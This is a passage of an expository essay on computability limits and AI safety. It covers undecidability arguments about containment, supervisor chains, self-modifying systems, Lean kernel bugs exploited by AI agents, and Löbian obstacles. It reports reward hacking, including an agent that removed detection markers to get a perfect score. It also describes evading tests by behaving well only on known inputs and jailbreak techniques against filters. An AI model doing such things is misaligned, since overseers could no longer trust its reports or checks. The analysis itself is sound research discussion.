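| Wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "always halts" | −32 |

If a model gives a program probability p of halting, its expected score for answering that the program halts is 2p − 32(1 − p) points. This is positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94 percent. The scoring therefore discourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommended for tests of language models.

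Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers per program from each model and drew ten of them at random. They kept a verdict only if none of the ten contradicted it, and otherwise recorded "unknown". With voting, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Among the competition's specialised tools, only the winner, PROTON, did better. Voting helped weaker models most, raising Qwen3-32B from 225 points to 2,895 and GPT-4o from −5,145 to 546.

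The models were much worse at proving their verdicts. For a program that can run forever, they had to describe an infinite run as a graph of states and transitions, which a separate tool then checked. Only about 41 percent of the correct "can run forever" verdicts from GPT-5 and Claude came with a valid graph. That share might be somewhat higher in the competition itself, which uses several checking tools. Most rejected graphs were correctly formatted, but their content failed the check. On 40 short programs, 80 percent of Claude's first attempts at a graph were valid. When Claude could instead state the condition under which the program runs forever, such as "x < 0 and y = 0", it was right 87 percent of the time.

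The models did not have to prove a verdict of "always halts", so their scores partly reflect correct but unproven verdicts. A model can be right very often without being sound, which means never giving a wrong verdict. One remedy is to have the model suggest a ranking function and a separate program check it. Other researchers have already used language models to suggest such functions.

None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem. The test includes only programs whose behaviour the competition's organisers already know. The results show that models can analyse many programs of the kind people write. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once. Renaming functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers. Both leading models date from 2025.

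### Writing a program together with its proof

An analyser must handle any program it is given, but a programmer can choose to write one that is easier to analyse. If it is hard to prove that a search ends, the programmer can make the search stop after a billion steps.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers often have to help the verifier by adding loop invariants and "decreases" clauses to their code. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop, and a "decreases" clause supplies a ranking function. For the subtraction loop above, the invariant is "a and b are positive" and the clause is "a + b".

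Proving a program correct used to take a lot of work. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for C, take eight times as many lines as the compiler. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs much less work. It does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

In theory, if we accept only programs that a fixed sound system F can prove to halt on every number, we lose the ability to compute some functions. A program can list the accepted programs, so a diagonal argument gives another program that halts on every number and computes a function that none of them computes.

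In practice, the loss hardly matters. Suppose a program always finishes within 2^n steps on inputs of length n, but F cannot prove this. If we add a counter that stops the program after 2^n steps, its results stay the same and F can prove that it halts. The same works for any other time limit if F can prove that calculating the limit always ends. We lose only the functions that take longer to compute than every such limit.

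### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever crash, but Claude found proofs for these particular libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many varied inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about all inputs up to a set size and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor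 running Linux.

There are more than 10^150,000,000 inputs below that limit. Testing each one would settle the question in principle, but nobody could finish. A proof can cover them all at once, as the ranking function did for the subtraction loop. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, library uses that don't appear in the test programs, or hardware that behaves differently from the model.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. During this work Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets its published specification, which is a stronger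 property than not crashing.

The x86 processors in most PCs and servers have a more complex instruction set than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. People guided the AI models that worked on the proof.

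### Is the safety of an AI system undecidable?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no program can reliably prevent a superintelligent AI from harming people. The proof assumes a precise definition of harm and resembles that of Rice's theorem. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then does something harmful. This program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

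The paper's title is stronger than this result. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one, and they prove that no guard can always do both. A guard that blocks every run it cannot prove harmless would let no harm through, but it would also block some harmless runs.

To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. An ordinary laptop can too, if we ignore its limited memory, and we can still prove that a particular calculator program on it adds correctly. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably, but a system that can run unpredictable programs will not necessarily run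 them.

Alfonseca and colleagues set formal verification aside because it works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. A Turing-complete language does not rule out verification, since libexpat is written in C, which is Turing-complete if we ignore limits on memory. The state of the world is a greater difficulty, because a proof about harm would need a mathematical model of the system's surroundings.

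They also compare the problem with Busy Beavers, and cite about 40 five-state Turing machines whose behaviour was then unknown. Volunteers have since settled all of them while determining the fifth Busy Beaver value, but no program can do the same for machines of every size.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to safety and also correctly argues from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to describe a general AI will fail to prove some true statements about safety. A verifier that accepts only AI systems proved safe will therefore reject some safe ones, but the argument doesn't show that any particular design is among those rejected.

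### Can we verify a system that rewrites itself?

Gumbau Mezquita also considers AI systems that modify their own code. An update rule turns each program into its next version. For a certain class of update rules, the paper proves that no program can decide, for every program x, whether the update preserves x's status, meaning that x and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The rules in this class meet three conditions:

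- What the next version computes depends only on what the present version computes.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and the rule leaves it unsafe.

Under these conditions, whether the update preserves a program's status depends only on what the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system's present version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing what it computes. An example in the paper shows that this does not follow. There, a program is "safe" if it returns an answer for every input. The update keeps the program's answer for the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. In this example,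 it is undecidable whether the *present* version is safe, but the conclusion assumes we already know that.

Other update rules make it undecidable whether a future version will be harmful. Suppose each program stores the text of another program T, and the update replaces the storing program with one that runs T and then does harm. Even if the present version does nothing, the next one is harmful if and only if T halts, and no algorithm can predict this for every T.

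But developers don't have to allow such updates. They could put a fixed gatekeeper outside the system that installs a new version only if a proof checker has accepted a proof of its safety. If the axioms are sound and the system cannot tamper with the gatekeeper, every version will be safe, so a system doesn't have to stop changing to have a lasting guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita concedes elsewhere in the paper that the theorem need not apply if developers restrict the permitted updates, "at the cost of sacrificing some self-improvement capacity".

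The gatekeeper would reject some safe updates because nobody had found a proof for them, or because none exists. The old version would also have to keep running until the check was finished because, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, a system that switches earlier is acting without a certificate. To update the gatekeeper itself, a system would have to show that its own methods of proof are reliable, a further problem that the next section covers.

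### Who supervises the supervisor?

Some researchers hope to have one AI system supervise another, and a third supervise the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this cannot provide a guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will see only part of that system's behaviour and can miss violations in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to see everything is a general AI that also needs supervision, so any finite chain ends with a supervisor that nobody has verified.

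The paper supports the first half of this argument with a simple construction. If we know which finitely many inputs a supervisor will test, we can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This unsafe system would pass every test, which is a good reason not to treat test results as proof of safety. Random tests are harder to evade. A system that misbehaves on 1 percent of inputs has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests, although a system that misbehaves only on very rare inputs could still pass.

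A verifier that can read a system's code can learn something about infinitely many runs without observing any of them. Checking the ranking function for the subtraction loop is one example. Gumbau Mezquita is therefore wrong to claim that every verifier that finishes in finite time must look at only a limited part of a system's behaviour.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the second half is wrong to assume that a supervisor must be at least as powerful as the system it checks. In November 2026 Lean's kernel accepted Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not have found by itself in any reasonable time. A small, fixed checker can therefore supervise a far more capable system if that system must supply the proofs. The theorem about chains of supervisors does not cover this arrangement, because it assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself.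 The checker needs no supervisor of its own, but we still have to trust it and its axioms.

Without proofs, a regress of checkers is a real concern. If one language model is used to judge whether another's business advice is honest, its verdict may be wrong, and so may a third model's assessment of that verdict. Computability theory does not establish how often these errors will occur.

### Gödel's theorem and forbidden prompts

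In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) tries to extend Gödel's theorem to the filters that stop users from obtaining dangerous information from a language model. An organisation's policy forbids certain prompts, and attackers look for forbidden prompts that get past the filter. Vassilev concludes that such prompts exist for every policy.

The proof adapts Chaitin's theorem. Vassilev considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. The statement is true for some x, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of length n or less. But if n is large enough, no checker that accepts only true statements can confirm it for any x. If one could, a program shorter than n could search the forbidden prompts for a confirmed case and output that x, which would contradict the statement.

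But a filter only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, not how long a program must be to print it. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A filter that looks for this word will catch all of the infinitely many forbidden prompts, including those whose complexity nobody can determine. The policy may be poor, but the filter enforces it perfectly, so Vassilev's conclusion cannot hold for every policy.

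The proof even assumes that a perfect filter exists, because its program must list all forbidden prompts up to a given length. Any program that can do this can also tell whether a particular prompt is forbidden, by listing all forbidden prompts up to that prompt's length and checking whether it appears.

Vassilev gives a second version for models that can read only a limited amount of text. The same objection applies to it, along with another. If short programs can print all the forbidden prompts, the statement in the proof is false for every one of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker cannot confirm the statement, but the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker cannot confirm.

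Attackers get past real filters. Vassilev cites attacks that hide a forbidden word in a picture made of typed characters, and others that lead the model towards a forbidden subject over several harmless-looking messages. These attacks work because a rule that covers every way of asking for something dangerous is hard to write. Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the policy is sensible even without the theorem.

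### Building AI from verified parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They call an AI system aligned if a given judge function approves all its outputs. No program can decide this for every system, so they propose building systems from parts proved to be aligned, using only operations proved to preserve alignment. Engineers could build infinitely many different systems this way, each with a proof.

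The simplest example Melo and colleagues give is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always halts. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, we could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and submit every output to the judge. Melo and colleagues argue that halting makes alignment decidable, but this example also depends on the limit on input length. Given any program T, we can write another program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs "harm" if T has halted by then and "fine" otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs "harm" for some n exactly when T halts, so no general method can decide whether every output of an always-halting program is acceptable.

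Their second design avoids this problem. A filter passes each of the model's outputs to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a standard output that the judge is known to approve. The judge therefore approves everything the system outputs, for inputs of any length, and nobody has to predict what the model will do.

The design requires that the model and the judge halt and that every input have an approved output. A chatbot can usually meet the second requirement by declining to answer, but a driverless car on a busy road might have no default action that is always safe.

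An agent that calls a language model in a loop might never produce a final output for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a reward that falls steeply as time passes, which encourages it to stop but, unlike the counter, doesn't guarantee that it will. For the analysis to be practical, they suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, not 2^1,000,000. A computer that examined a billion billion states per second would get through 2^80 states in about two weeks.

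Gumbau Mezquita replies, as the fifth section describes, that no program can decide safety across all finite hardware. But Melo and colleagues need only a proof for each system they build, not a program that decides every case. Moving a system to new hardware requires either a proof that covers all the permitted configurations or a new proof before each move.

Both papers accept that no test works for every system and that some systems have proofs. They differ over how much we would give up by using only systems with proofs. Gumbau Mezquita thinks we would have to give up general intelligence, but the theorems don't show this. Melo and colleagues also don't show that a highly capable AI could be built from verified parts.

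The 123 libraries are evidence that useful software can have proofs even if its developers never planned for them. But those proofs are about crashes in ordinary code. Proving anything comparable about a neural network may be much harder, because its billions of parameters come from training and not from a design someone could explain. The filter avoids this difficulty because its guarantee depends on the judge and the code around the network, not on how the network works.

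### What does "safe" mean?

A filter depends entirely on its judge function. Melo and colleagues say that defining this function is the main difficulty in practice, while Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone has already done the equivalent. Rice's theorem applies only once "safe" has a precise meaning, because until then there is no exact question for a program to decide.

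For ordinary software, too, deciding what to prove is now often harder than proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that a checked proof covers only its model of the program and its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. They find that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing suitable assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

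Unlike "never reads outside its own memory", which is a precise property of a program, "never harms anyone" depends on what happens outside the computer. The same instructions for mixing two chemicals might help one reader clean a kitchen and another poison someone. To prove that such instructions are harmless, we would need a mathematical model of what readers might do, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

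Even with an oracle for the halting problem, we would still have to decide which outputs of an AI program a judge function should reject. Given such a function and an AI program that always halts, we could write a search that tries every possible input and stops at the first output the judge rejects. We could then ask the oracle whether the search ever stops, which would tell us whether the judge approves everything the program can output.

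## Can a prover establish its own reliability?

A consistent prover with enough arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, it cannot even prove that a particular sentence is true if provable, unless it can already prove the sentence itself. However, the false proofs that got past Lean's checker in 2026 exploited programming errors, which can be found and fixed despite Gödel's and Löb's theorems. Löb's theorem also limits an AI system that requires proof before it changes its own code, and some designs use tests or probabilities instead.

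### Löb's theorem

Gödel's unprovable sentence is true exactly if the formal system F does not prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is true exactly if F *does* prove it. Such a sentence could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb showed in 1955 that F always proves it. His argument gave a more general theorem, which holds for any statement A and any F covered by Gödel's second theorem:

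> If F proves "if F proves A, then A", then F proves A.

We can derive it from the second theorem, by which a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A" but does not prove A.
2. Add not-A to F as an axiom. The new system is consistent, because if not-A led to a contradiction, F could prove A.
3. The new system proves not-A. Together with the statement in step 1, this lets it prove that F does not prove A.
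4. The new system can also repeat the reasoning in step 2, so it can conclude that it is itself consistent.
5. By the second theorem, no consistent system can do this, so F must prove A after all.

Step 4 requires an F that can prove certain facts about its own proofs. In their Lean proofs of Gödel's theorems, Saitou and Noguchi identify three conditions for this. Whenever F proves a statement, it must also be able to prove that the statement is provable in F. F must be able to prove that it meets this first condition. It must also be able to prove that applying modus ponens to its theorems always yields another theorem.

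By the definition of Henkin's sentence H, F proves "if F proves H, then H", so by Löb's theorem F proves H. If A is "0 = 1", then "if F proves A, then A" amounts to "F is consistent", and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem.

If we could show in the set theory ZFC that any ZFC proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be correct, Löb's theorem would turn our argument into a ZFC proof of the conjecture. Proving in ZFC that such a proof would be correct is therefore as hard as proving the conjecture itself.

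F can still prove, for any particular string s, that if s is an F-proof of A, then A. If s is such a proof, F proves A, and otherwise F can verify that it is not one by checking s. But F cannot combine these infinitely many statements into one about all strings.

### Are the axioms consistent?

We can doubt a machine-checked theorem because the axioms might be inconsistent, the checker's code might contain an error, or the formal statement might not be the one people meant. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, makes a similar distinction in an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Gödel's second theorem mainly concerns the doubt about the axioms.

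In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro recalls his earlier result measuring the strength of Lean's logic by *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory, such as forming the set of all subsets. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, and each further one gives a stronger system. Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent if, for every n, ZFC remains consistent when we add the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals.

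Benjamin Werner proved a converse to Carneiro's result in 1997, for a logic that Lean's includes. For each n, Lean can therefore prove that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. But if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove the single statement that this holds for every n, because Carneiro's result would then let it prove its own consistency.

Two systems can be equally strong in this sense and still disagree. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC and ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If either is consistent, so is the other, but then the second proves something false. Equal strength is therefore not enough to show that a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals should believe the twin prime conjecture if someone proves it in Lean. Bresolin and Mamino justify that belief by showing that Lean and this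 set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

For some theorems, a proof in F establishes truth as long as F is consistent. If F proved that a program never halts when it does halt, F would be inconsistent, because it could also verify the run that halts. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this to statements that a program never does something unsafe. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a particular program never halts, so a Lean proof of it would establish its truth if Lean's logic is consistent. However, a consistent system could prove the twin prime conjecture even if the conjecture were false.

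### Is the checker's code correct?

Gödel's theorem does not prevent Lean from proving that a particular program accepts only proofs that follow Lean's rules. This is a statement about the program, and it can be true even if the rules are inconsistent. In the Lean4Lean project, Carneiro is working towards such a proof for a second checker, written in Lean itself. The checker can already handle all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official C++ kernel.

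Carneiro has proved the correctness of the checker's main functions, which work out the type of an expression, simplify expressions and compare them. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define objects such as the natural numbers, or the step that adds a new theorem to the library. It also depends on an unproved conjecture that every expression has essentially one type, and an earlier proof of this contained a mistake. In a talk in January 2026, Carneiro noted that nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

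Gödel's theorem does affect one part of the project, because a proof that the checker always stops would probably need assumptions strong enough to show that Lean is consistent. In any case, some expressions in Lean's logic can be simplified forever. Carneiro's checker avoids endless runs by stopping after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib.

Using Lean to verify a Lean checker is somewhat circular, since a faulty kernel could accept a faulty proof about the checker. But the attempt has already exposed a real error. To save time, Lean stored a short summary with each expression, including whether it contained variables. If an expression was nested too deeply for the summary, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which meant "no variables". An expression nested about 16.8 million levels deep could make Lean treat two different levels of its type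 system as equal. Carneiro found the error because he could not complete the proof that this code was correct.

*The Equational Theories Project* describes a *soundness bug* as one that lets the kernel certify false statements, and in particular the statement "False", from which every other statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends independent checkers as a protection against such bugs. Lean's release notes report five of them between July and September 2026:

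| Fixed | What went wrong | Found by | What stopped the false proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted definitions with leftover variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Checking with the tool comparator |
| 28 July | It skipped some checks on nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar | The independent checker nanoda |
| 21 August | It stored equalities in a way that made its answers depend on the order of questions | OpenAI's models | nanoda |
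| 21 August | It could mistake a proposition for ordinary data | OpenAI's models | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | OpenAI's models | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

The bug from 22 July needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, according to Lean (2026). Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was not vulnerable to it, but the next bug could get past comparator. Kumar had used this second bug, with help from AI, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which is that we always reach 1 if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of False three days later, and Lean's developers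 released a fix within an hour of the report.

The August bugs show how small such an error can be. The kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test sometimes misses an equality, but any equality it finds is reliable. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, the kernel grouped all three and from then on treated a and c as equal, even where the test alone would have missed that equality. According to Lean (2026), an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different proofs of False.

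Independent checkers help because a false proof has to get past all of them. In June 2026, Lean (2026) listed four kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean, on a site where anyone can submit another. But different checkers can share a mistake, as the official kernel and nanoda did in August. One proof can also exploit a different bug in each checker. Lean (2026) reports that Kumar did this with the bug from 28 July and a separate one in nanoda.

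Lean (2026) points out that the August bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so people who check only their own proofs face little risk from them. AI-generated proofs need more care, because developers who reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof reward it for exploiting a bug as much as for doing mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends using the strictest available checks during training.

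Errors outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. Before version 4.20.0, one of Lean's proof-finding commands could report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof that exploits a flaw in a function for cutting up strings and appears with Lean's blue checkmarks next to it. Lean also has an optional shortcut that accepts the result of compiled code, so a proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler being correct.

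The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was built for Lean 4.33.1, which includes the fixes for all five kernel bugs. Schiller searched the proof's files and found no use of the compiled-code shortcut. One of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche, has its own correctness proof. That correctness proof does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because it assumes axioms from outside the logic that con-leche checks.

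### Is it the right statement?

A perfect checker with consistent axioms can still certify a theorem that differs from the one we meant to prove. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, warns about default values. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Lean defines the smallest member of the empty set of whole numbers as 0. Suppose we want to show that some number below 10 has a certain property, and write this as "the smallest number with the property is less than 10". If no number has the property, we can still prove the statement in Lean, because 0 is less than 10.

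People have to compare the formal statement with what they meant, but they don't have to understand every step of the proof. Nielsen, a critic, objected that the Riemann proof includes a geometric condition defined as "True", and concluded that it proves only a tautology. Schiller rebuilt the files, which took 52 hours on 20 processor cores, and confirmed that the proof includes this trivial condition. But the final theorem is still Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of "5 = 2 + 3" is still valid if it also includes a proof of "True". An empty condition in the final statement would be a problem, because it could make the theorem weaker than intended.

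The compression program lean-zip illustrates two of these doubts. As *who watches the watchers* recounts, ten AI agents wrote it and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The author still found two bugs. One let an attacker exhaust the program's resources, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

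### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied AI agents that build their own successors and try to prove that the successors will act well. They called an agent design *tiling* if it approves successors of the same design, like tiles that repeat across a floor. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* summarises the difficulty they found, the *Löbian obstacle*.

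Suppose program A₀ runs a reservoir and takes an action only if it has a proof in F that the action is safe. It could hand control to A₁, a faster program that follows the same rule.

1. Tomorrow A₁ will receive a weather report and choose an action x. A₀ does not know yet what x will be.
2. By analysing A₁'s code, A₀ can prove that if A₁ takes action x, then F proves "x is safe".
3. To approve A₁, A₀ has to prove that if A₁ takes action x, then x is safe. It still needs the step "if F proves 'x is safe', then x is safe".
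4. By Löb's theorem, F proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

A₀ could go through every possible action and weather report in advance, but then it would have to do all of A₁'s reasoning itself. Despite the obstacle, A₁ may be perfectly safe if F is sound, but A₀ cannot prove it in this way.

A₀ could approve A₁ if it used F plus an axiom that F's proofs about safety are correct. But A₁, which uses only F, could not approve a successor that also uses F. Ten such axioms, each added to the system before it, would allow ten handovers, each to a successor with a weaker system. Extending the sequence through Cantor's infinite numbers, as Turing did, would still not allow endless handovers, because those numbers cannot decrease forever.

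Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a way to avoid this loss of strength. They add a symbol κ to the language for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. Each agent proves only that its plan is safe for κ steps. Under a new axiom, if the system proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, and κ is greater than 0, then the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. A₀ can therefore trust A₁ for κ − 1 steps and add its own first step to get κ. Each later agent can do the same with its successor, using the same axioms.

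No agent in the chain can prove that κ is greater than 0, so as far as the agents can prove, the guarantee might cover no steps at all. People who accept the underlying axioms can show from outside that the guarantee holds for every value of κ.

Löb's theorem also limits the gatekeeper from the previous section, which installs only versions proved safe, when it has to approve its own replacement. It cannot in general prove that everything the new gatekeeper accepts will be safe, but it may be able to prove that the new gatekeeper accepts nothing the old one would reject. The system could then switch to faster code without relying on new axioms, though we would still have to trust the old ones.

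### Gödel machines

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. While one part of the program acts in the world, another searches for a proof that switching to some new version now would bring more expected reward than continuing the search. The program switches only if it finds such a proof. Since the expected reward from continuing the search takes into account the chance of finding an even better version later, Schmidhuber concluded that every switch is the best available one, given the axioms.

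Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Löb's theorem makes this a serious restriction. If the new version will also rewrite itself based on its own proofs, a proof of its value has to cover those later rewrites, which puts the machine in the same position as A₀. Even without this problem, it would be very hard to prove that changing a complicated program will bring more reward in the real world.

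The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. The agent proposes changes to its own software, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, and the system picks versions from this archive to change further. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent, although the language model had not changed.

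This method never proves that a new version is better, so Löb's theorem does not limit it. But good performance on a test may not carry over to other tasks, and an agent can improve its score in ways the developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false reports.

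### Growing confidence without proof

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) how a program can become confident in its axioms without proving them consistent. Every day, their program gives each mathematical statement a probability, which we can think of as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if F proves the statement. They designed the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

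Pick any computable function f, however fast it grows, such as 10^(10^n). On day n, consider the statement "F has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer". If F is consistent, the probability that the program gives this statement approaches 1 as n increases. Here is the idea of the proof:

1. Suppose the price of that day's ticket is below 90 cents on infinitely many days.
2. A trader buys a ticket on one of those days, waits for it to pay out, and then buys another.
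3. Each ticket does pay out eventually, because the statement is true and F can prove it by checking all strings up to that length.
4. The trader makes more than 10 cents each time, so the profits grow without limit, which the design rules out. The price is therefore below 90 cents on only finitely many days.

The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar. The program does not need to check all those strings before it becomes confident, and on most days it could not have done so.

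Gödel's theorem still applies to the unlimited statement "F is consistent". If F is sound, it can neither prove nor refute this statement, and the program's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1. The result about f(n) also assumes that F is consistent. If F had a contradiction whose shortest proof was too long for anyone to have found, the program could be just as confident for a long time and be wrong.

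The program can also trust its own future judgements. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 70 percent, it now gives the statement about 70 percent or more. Löb's theorem does not forbid this trust, because a high probability is not a proof. The known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

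## Do human mathematicians escape the limits?

Nobody has shown that human mathematicians escape these limits. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can do everything a human mathematician can. Their arguments work only if mathematicians can be certain that their own reasoning is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not provide that certainty. Gödel himself drew a weaker but much better supported conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

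### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, describes a kind of game. A mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, goes first and names one definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then looks for something that the mind can do and the machine cannot. He argues as follows:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
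2. A machine that models a mathematician must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G(F), which is true exactly if F does not prove it.
4. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not an adequate model.

The mechanist can't answer this objection by adding G(F) to the machine as an axiom, or a series of such sentences generated by a rule, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

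Turing remarked in 1950 that a person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has not beaten all machines at once, because another machine may answer it correctly. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to beat them all at once, because finding one failure in each machine the mechanist might name is enough to show that no machine is the same as a mind. His reply is correct, provided that step 4 holds for every one of those machines.

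### Is the Gödel sentence true?

Ernest Nagel and James Newman put forward an earlier version of the argument in 1956, and in 1960 Hilary Putnam attacked step 4. A mathematician can prove only the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", which F can usually prove too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent.

Telling whether a formal system is consistent can be as hard as any open problem. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody could tell whether its Gödel sentence was true. The proof of November 2026 settled that case, but Goldbach's conjecture works just as well. Peano arithmetic could verify any counterexample to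 the conjecture, so adding it as an axiom gives a consistent system if and only if the conjecture is true.

We can replace Goldbach's conjecture with the statement "p never halts" for any program p. Someone who could recognise every consistent system as consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. As Koellner points out, an argument that mathematicians surpass machines cannot start by assuming that mathematicians have this ability.

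Lucas acknowledges that the theorem by itself shows only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. He does not claim that he can judge the consistency of every system, but he argues that the machine is supposed to be a model of *him*. If he is consistent, an inconsistent machine is a bad model, and he can see that the Gödel sentence of a consistent one is true. The argument depends on whether he can know that he is consistent.

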